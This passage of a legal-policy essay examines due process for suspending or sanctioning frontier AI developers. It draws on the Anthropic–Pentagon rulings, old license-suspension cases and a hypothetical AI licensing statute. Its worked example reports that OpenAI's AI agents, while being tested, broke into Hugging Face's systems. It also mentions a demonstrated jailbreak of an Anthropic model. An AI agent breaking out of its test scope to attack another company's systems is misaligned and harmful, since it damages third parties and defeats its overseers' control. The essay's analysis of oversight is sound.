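The government's best argument that it had given notice was the February 24 meeting, where Hegseth told Anthropic exactly what would happen if it refused. Lin thought this only told the company that officials disliked its contract terms, and she was right that it was not enough. Anthropic had three days to give in, but nobody had told it about the supposed ability to disable Claude, so it could not dispute that claim.

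She relied heavily on the D.C. Circuit's August 18 decision about Hesai, a Chinese company that the government had listed as a "Chinese military company". Before listing a company, the government must notify it, share the unclassified evidence and accept at least a written reply, unless the government shows a particular need for urgency. But the D.C. Circuit left Hesai's listing in place while the government corrected its procedure. A developer could likewise win a challenge over lack of notice and still remain under the sanction.

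Lin went further for Anthropic because she also found that the designation did not fit section 3252 and that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech. She held that the department and eight other agencies had violated section 558(b), which allows agencies to impose sanctions only as the law authorizes and is separate from the second chance in section 558(c). Lin had already blocked the measures temporarily on March 26, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) found that the lack of notice probably violated due process. In August she made the block permanent and refused to delay it for even a week.

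### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later, a divided D.C. Circuit panel ruled against Anthropic on the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao.

Section 4713 normally requires an agency to notify a company and give it 30 days to respond before excluding it. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency can act first, but it must then give notice and consider the company's response as soon as practicable. Hegseth had found that such an interest required immediate action.

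The panel held that this was constitutional. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas relied on the fact that the department promptly notified Anthropic, gave its reasons and let the company contest the decision. The court cited the Iran War, which began within days of the dispute, as evidence of urgency, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic responded after the exclusion, but its answers did not change Hegseth's mind.

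The department had given itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which is hard to reconcile with having no time for a written reply. The government could fairly say that a long transition has to start early, especially during a war, but it is less clear that a week's delay would have mattered. Anthropic's argument that the department had kept using Claude did not persuade the panel.

The judges also disagreed about harm. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the panel doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic's reputation much, because the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. Judge Walton had reasoned similarly about Cardinal's size. Lin gave Anthropic's growth little weight because it came after she had blocked the measures in her case. Her reasoning is incomplete, since the section 4713 designation stayed in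 force throughout. But that designation covered only defense work, while Hegseth's February order had barred contractors from any business with the company.

The two rulings are partly compatible because they concern different statutes, and because section 4713 offered Anthropic a later process while the February announcements did not. But the judges drew opposite conclusions about urgency from largely the same events. Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington because she read section 4713 to cover only hostile or deceptive conduct, not safety restrictions that a company applies openly.

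For now, Anthropic has won under one statute and lost under the other, so the department can still exclude Claude from its systems and contracts. The Washington decision carries more legal weight because it binds later panels of that court and the federal trial judges below it, while a trial judge's ruling binds no other judge. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and that the request was still pending in mid-November. Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought this one had a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which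 the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

### For and against licensing

Supporters of licensing can argue that the government already restricts frontier models under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. A licensing statute could require safety tests before release, so regulators would less often have to pull a model that millions of people were using. It could also specify in advance what justifies a suspension, who has to find the facts and how soon the developer gets a hearing, none of which Anthropic knew when it received the June 12 letter.

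Opponents can answer that a license would give officials much more power than a procurement ban, since a suspension could stop all of a developer's business with a model. Lin found that officials had used national security powers to punish a critic. The D.C. Circuit disagreed about the motive, but it read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover the safety restrictions that Anthropic had trained into its product. A vague ground for suspension in a licensing law could be read just as broadly. Licensing would also cost small developers proportionally more than large ones and do little about models that people can download from abroad.

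## How the cases would apply to a suspended frontier AI license

Under a hypothetical statute, Congress creates a license for frontier AI developers and lets a regulator suspend or revoke it only for cause, such as a serious safety failure. This would be a sharp change because, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 bars any mandatory licensing requirement for frontier models.

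The words "only for cause" make the license property under *Roth* and *Barchi*. Without them, most of the suspension cases would not help a developer, though it could still argue that officials had damaged its reputation and shut it out of a line of business, as Anthropic did successfully in California.

Congress could also weaken the developer's position by making license terms short. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would run very large training jobs only with a digital license from an authority. The license could expire quickly, so the authority could in effect revoke it by not renewing it. A regulator that declined to renew a license might argue that it had taken nothing away. That argument would fail if the statute promised renewal to every developer who met the conditions, but it might succeed if renewal was up to the regulator.

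The order that took Fable 5 offline avoided the issue in another way, because it did not suspend a license. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a license for something it was already doing. Legal writing on the episode has mostly been about whether Commerce had that power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought export law plausibly covered the model's weights but was much less sure that it covered ordinary remote use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. For remote access to count as an export, a company has to "release" technology to a foreigner, and someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code. Neither essay discusses *Barchi* or *Mallen*, or how soon Anthropic should have had a hearing. Courts would have to decide how soon a hearing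 was due if the government suspended a license that it could remove only for cause.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had no frontier AI license, but suppose it had held one and a regulator had suspended it on July 21, the day OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility.

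| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11 to 13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own models were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its finding; the imaginary regulator suspends its license |
| July 27 | Hugging Face publishes a detailed reconstruction |
| July 30 | Hugging Face corrects part of its account |
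| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its report, and two outside research groups publish theirs |

The regulator would have acted a day after the company learned the facts and eight days after the attack ended. Unlike the FDIC in Mallen's case and the DEA in Cardinal's, it would not have to explain weeks of inaction.

The regulator would still have to explain why it skipped the warning that section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires. The exception for willful violations fits badly. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The regulator would have to rely on the public safety exception, and its case would be fairly good. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) was still reviewing what had happened, so nobody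 outside the company could be confident that it would not happen again.

Giving OpenAI a day or two to respond in writing would have done little harm, particularly if it agreed to stop the tests in the meantime. *Homar* suggests that the regulator would not have to offer that chance if it had reliable evidence and held a prompt hearing afterward. Whether the regulator met the first condition depends on what counts as reliable evidence.

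### What the regulator could rely on

#### The company's admission

The best evidence on July 21 would be OpenAI's own statement. The closest precedent is *Love*, because OpenAI could hardly dispute its announcement, just as Love did not dispute his convictions. The admission would be credible because it was against OpenAI's interest and the victim had already reported a breach. No hearing would be needed to establish that the breach had taken place.

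Love's convictions settled every question that mattered under the Illinois rules. OpenAI's admission would establish what its agents had done but not whether they were likely to do it again, and that risk is presumably why a regulator would suspend the license. Mallen's indictment had a similar gap, which Justice Stevens filled by reasoning that the indictment itself would alarm depositors, but a regulator trying to prevent more break-ins can't use that argument.

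The details also changed after July 21. On July 29 OpenAI said outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping it check its understanding of what the models had done. That day *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) was still sorting what people knew from what they did not. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that Hugging Face corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and which datasets it involved, and on July 30 corrected what it had said about third parties. A regulator that had put those details in its order would have had to revise it, but not if the order had relied only on the admitted breach.

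Suspending a company's license because of something it admitted also gives other companies a reason to keep quiet. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, warns that companies may be less open about vulnerabilities if disclosure leads to recalls. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI confirmed its role roughly ten days after the intrusion, though it had known for only part of that time. If a license had been at stake, its lawyers might have wanted to wait longer. Massachusetts faced a similar problem with drunk driving and penalized drivers who refused the breath test. An AI law could likewise make late reporting a separate ground for suspension and promise milder interim measures to companies that report promptly.

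#### A failed test

A law could require a model to pass a safety test, set the passing score in advance, and let the regulator suspend a developer whose model failed. Such a law would combine *Barchi*'s laboratory result with the published rules that Justice Blackmun praised in *Love*. Setting the score in advance would stop officials from choosing a standard after they know which company it will affect. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes Shakeel Hashim's criticism that the June order against Anthropic was "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds".

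A precise threshold can still measure the wrong thing. In *Barchi*, having the drug in the horse was itself the violation. A high score on a hacking test shows that a model has an ability, but the danger depends on the safeguards around the model and who can use it. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, wrote that the science of AI evaluation was "very much in its infancy" and that even leading developers discovered safety problems after training and deployment. Testing may have improved in the almost three years since, but a regulator would still have to show that the score meant what the law assumed.

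Courts would probably accept a failed test as probable cause, since in *Barchi* they accepted a result that nobody outside the racing board had checked. The developer should still get a second test before the suspension or within days of it, as horse trainers now do under HISA. Repeating a test should usually be easier with a model than with a urine sample, which can run out.

#### An outside evaluator

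The closest precedents for an outside evaluator are the grand jury in *Mallen* and the state police in *Homar*. METR and Redwood Research, which reported their 91-page analysis on August 26, are independent research organizations. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI requested the analysis and limited it to events between July 7 and July 13.

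A banker under investigation does not choose the grand jury or the period it examines. The report's analysis also stops on July 13, so it cannot show whether OpenAI fixed the problem afterward, which a regulator would most want to know when deciding whether to return the license. An AI law could have the regulator appoint the evaluator and set the scope, and require the company to pay for the evaluation and cooperate with it.

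In June, too, the government relied on someone outside the agency. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. Rozenshtein writes that the partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies its computing power. An investor has little reason to invent a problem with the company, so this was decent evidence. But it was still a witness's report, and no neutral body had weighed it against Anthropic's answer.

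#### The regulator's own judgment

Without a test or an evaluator, the regulator would both gather the evidence and decide what it meant, as the DEA did in *Cardinal Health*. The June order came close to this. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Other agencies are not as independent as a grand jury, but they might have asked questions that Commerce had not.

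On July 21 the regulator would have an admitted breach and its own opinion that another was likely. This evidence is stronger than the evidence against Barchi, because nobody disputed the event or who was responsible. It is probably enough to begin a suspension, but it is weak support for one that lasts for months.

### The hearing clock

The table applies the schedules from the earlier cases and laws to the worked example. It assumes that OpenAI asked for a hearing on July 21 and that officials took all the time they were allowed. For the DEA, it uses the actual wait in Cardinal's case.

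| Schedule | Hearing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, review of the emergency finding only | None required | July 26 |
| New York City taxi rule since 2021 | July 31 | September 10 |
| Aviation, whole appeal | No separate deadline | September 19 |
| FDIC, for indicted bankers | August 20 | October 19 |
| DEA, as in *Cardinal Health* | September 20 | No deadline |

Frontier models go out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the second-longest lead, after GPT-4's, at just over three months, which is about as long as a 90-day wait. A model that took the lead on July 21 and kept it for seven weeks would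 have lost it on September 8. On the FDIC's schedule, its developer could have waited almost six more weeks for a decision.

This is similar to the problem in *Barchi*, where the trainer could win his case after the races were over, except that OpenAI's suspension would still be in force in October, so a favorable ruling would give it something back. A model also keeps earning money after a rival passes it, and most leaders lose the top spot within a few months anyway. The owners in Justice Brennan's opinion who moved their horses to another trainer and left them there are a better comparison, because customers who switched to a competitor in August might stay with it. A suspension that also stopped training would delay the next model.

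A suspended license could stop a developer's whole business in frontier models, while Cardinal lost the use of one warehouse out of 28. A court could still reason, as Judge Walton did with Cardinal, that a big company can absorb the loss, but that would be less persuasive here. The harm from delay, one of the factors in *Mallen*, would usually weigh more in the developer's favor than it did in Mallen's.

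The breach also gives the regulator a good argument for taking its time. The independent reports came out 37 days after OpenAI's finding. At a hearing on July 31, officials would have had Hugging Face's four-day-old reconstruction and a correction from the day before. Even on August 20, they would have depended mostly on what the two companies said about themselves. Justice Stevens wrote in *Mallen* that an agency needs time to avoid a hasty mistake, and the facts here support that point better than the facts in *Mallen* did.

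The 37 days are not a firm minimum. No regulator was pressing for an answer, and the investigators might have shared preliminary findings much earlier. On the other hand, OpenAI invited the outside researchers in. A company fighting for its license might share less with them, although it would have more to gain by proving it had fixed the problem.

A regulator could respect both *Barchi* and *Mallen* by having someone review the emergency in the first week, deciding by early September whether the suspension should continue, and leaving revocation for later. That schedule would allow a week or so to read the independent reports, and the September decision would still come before a typical lead had run out. Waiting until October 19 would be hard to defend unless the regulator could say what it was still trying to find out.

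### Triggers

Objective triggers make the first decision faster and harder to abuse. In this example, the statute might list as a trigger a confirmed case of a developer's AI breaking into another company's systems. Maldonado also wants a public rating system for jailbreaks, modeled on the one for software vulnerabilities, so that "severe risk" has the same technical meaning for regulators and developers.

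She would also require the government to show, before it restricts an American model, that foreign models or open-weight models, which anyone can download, can't already do the same thing. That test makes sense for the June order, since Anthropic's main defense was that other models could find the same vulnerabilities. It is the wrong test for the July breach, because the harm came from how one company ran its own models and would be no less serious if a competitor's models could have done it too. Even when the concern is a model's capabilities, each developer could use the rule to defend a dangerous release by pointing to the previous one.

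New York City's list of charges for taxi drivers showed that a trigger is a reasonable way to start a suspension but a poor reason to continue one for months. A trigger should not fix the suspension's length either, since a 30-day suspension could end before anyone had decided whether the developer deserved it.

### Suspending part of a license

A regulator would have more options if Congress required separate licenses for data centers, for training a model, and for deploying it, as Smith suggested it could. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so with separate licenses a regulator could have suspended OpenAI's permission to run such tests without cutting off its paying customers, unless the regulator had reason to think that the released models were dangerous too.

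Without that choice, the June order's rule about foreigners ended up cutting off everyone. Maldonado notes that British lawmakers said hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. In *Thought for the week*, a column for privacy professionals, the lawyer Hengesbaugh advised companies to plan for losing access to models and to consider keeping more than one. On July 1 Fable 5 came back worldwide, while Mythos 5, the other suspended model, returned only to about 100 vetted American institutions. Maldonado calls this settlement proof that narrower options existed. It shows that one worked by the end of June, but not that officials could have designed one on the night of June 12.

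It also makes sense to exempt safety work, because a company that can't run its models can't find out what went wrong or test a repair. Rozenshtein made a similar point about the June order, that barring foreign employees from the models might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix them. The chip proposal would allow a basic set of safe uses whatever the state of the license. An exemption is much less useful if it takes weeks to get, as Illinois's hardship permits showed, so the suspension order itself should contain it.

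OpenAI's agents got out in the July breach while the company was testing them, so a broad exemption for testing would have protected the activity that caused the harm. A safety exemption would need conditions, such as an outside monitor or a ban on the kind of test that failed.

A court may also let a developer wait longer for a hearing after a partial suspension, because a developer that loses less has a weaker private interest under *Mathews*. Most developers would probably accept a longer wait in exchange for a narrower suspension.

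Congress could bar the regulator from ordering a full suspension unless nothing narrower would work. Section 4713, the procurement law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic, has a similar requirement. According to National Law Review, Secretary Hegseth found that no "less intrusive measures" were reasonably available. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge to his finding that an immediate designation was the only reasonable option, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports. If judges will accept such a finding largely on the official's word, the requirement protects a developer only when someone else reviews the finding early.

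### Reviewing the emergency

Aviation law provides this kind of check. Under its deadlines, OpenAI could have asked for a review as late as July 23 and had an answer by July 28. The reviewer could consider whether the trigger had occurred, whether another breach was likely before a fuller hearing, and whether a partial suspension would be enough, without having to reconstruct the attack.

The reviewer would have to understand the technology. Smith pointed out that machine learning expertise is concentrated in industry and academia, and a generalist judge with a week to decide may defer to the regulator. Congress could create a small standing panel with its own technical staff. The panel would need strict conflict-of-interest rules, since many qualified people have worked for a developer or a competitor.

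A week is also early to overturn a safety decision, as the later corrections show. The panel could therefore use something like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's test and leave the suspension in place if there is adequate evidence for it. Developers would rarely win outright under such a low standard, but the regulator would still have to put its reasons in writing within days. In June, Anthropic got only verbal evidence, and the public learned the letter's contents when Bloomberg published it on June 16.

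### A hearing about present danger

The fuller hearing should determine whether the developer is dangerous now. New York City lost the taxi case because its hearings never considered this question. OpenAI could not deny the breach, so a hearing limited to whether the breach had happened would be as meaningless as the taxi drivers' hearings. If the hearing also covered current danger, OpenAI could describe what it had changed, and the regulator's experts could try to break the new safeguards.

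Maldonado's model for the June dispute is the process security researchers already use for software flaws. The government would tell the company about the problem in confidence, set a deadline for fixing it, verify the fix, and escalate only if the problem remained. This resembles the second chance in section 558(c). The process suits an unexploited flaw better than a breach that has already hurt another company. After a breach, the repair period could run during a partial suspension instead of before it.

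Congress made indicted bankers prove that they were not a threat, while New York City's taxi commission must now prove that a driver is dangerous. For AI, it seems fair to divide the burden. The developer has the models and the records, so it should have to explain what went wrong and how it was fixed. The regulator should then have to show that a real danger remains. The taxi rule lifts a suspension automatically if the commission misses its deadline, but doing the same for an AI license after a serious breach would be reckless. The law could instead require the regulator to ask a court for a short extension and explain the delay.

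Some procedure of this sort has wide support, even among people who dislike licensing. Cato Institute (2026) calls pre-approval on the model of the Food and Drug Administration "deeply flawed" for AI but credits an established process with guaranteeing due process. That is too generous, because New York's racing law and the DEA's statute were established processes and license holders still had to sue over them. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for legislation because a later president can easily undo executive measures. Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process, and Maldonado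 asks for written notice, defined timelines and an appeal. Neither proposes a number of days, which was the issue in *Barchi* and *Mallen*.

### If the risk is catastrophic

Someone who thinks frontier AI could kill a great many people may find all this too considerate of a company's income, since a mistaken reinstatement could be a disaster and a mistaken suspension costs money. On that view, the regulator should take as long as it needs, and the earlier cases are no argument against doing so because nobody in them could have caused harm on that scale.

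The size of the risk is a strong reason to suspend first. The Supreme Court has let states suspend licenses before a hearing to protect drivers and even racing bettors, so it would very likely let a regulator do so to prevent a catastrophe. The risk is a much weaker reason to delay the hearing because, as Justice White wrote in *Barchi*, the state gains little from waiting once the suspension is in force. The risk should affect how sure the regulator must be before it returns the license. A hearing on August 20 could end with the suspension still in place because OpenAI had not shown that its repairs worked.

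A harder objection is that an early hearing could cause the disaster if it forced officials to rule before anyone understood the breach. The events of late July make this plausible. Officials should therefore be able to extend the suspension for a fixed period when the facts are still unclear, if they give reasons that a court can review. Agencies will be tempted to do this every time, so the law would need to limit the number of extensions. The DEA had no such limit and took five years to decide Morris & Dickson's case.

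The possibility of a catastrophe is not evidence about a particular company, because an official could say of almost any frontier model that it might help someone do terrible harm. *Mallen* requires "substantial assurance" that the suspension is not baseless, so the regulator would have to point to something this developer did or something its model has shown it can do.

For some models, a suspension would come too late. Maldonado points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the useful time to check one is before publication. At that stage, the developer would be asking for permission rather than trying to keep it, no customers would depend on the model yet, and the regulator would have less need to act without a hearing.

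### Secret and disputed evidence

In many AI cases, the government may have classified evidence or know of a jailbreak that it can't describe publicly without teaching people to use it. The two sides may also disagree about what the evidence means. In June, Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, while Anthropic said it had not been shown any jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Officials are more likely to make mistakes in these conditions than when they count traffic convictions.

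Under *Mallen*, a higher chance of a mistake is a reason to hold the hearing sooner. The regulator's best reply is that secrecy makes a quick hearing impractical. That will sometimes be true, but the secret is often a flaw in the developer's own model, and telling the developer about it spreads the information very little and helps the developer fix it. Maldonado would limit access to the rest to authorized people under rules for handling sensitive information. If the source really is secret, the regulator could at least share an unclassified summary.

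In technical disputes, unlike most factual disputes in the earlier cases, the parties can also often run the experiment again. Nobody could replay Montrym's conversation with the police, but a neutral laboratory can give two models the same task and compare the results. This works less well for an incident like the July breach, because the company may have changed the model since, the model may act differently the second time, and most of the records belong to the company.

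How closely judges would examine secret evidence is uncertain. Donohue (2026), writing in the *Stanford Law Review* about national security agencies in general, says that courts have become less willing to defer to them. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic three months later suggests otherwise. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court upheld the designation anyway, partly because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A developer can therefore disprove the main technical claim against it and still lose if the statute is loose enough to let the government rely on a weaker one.
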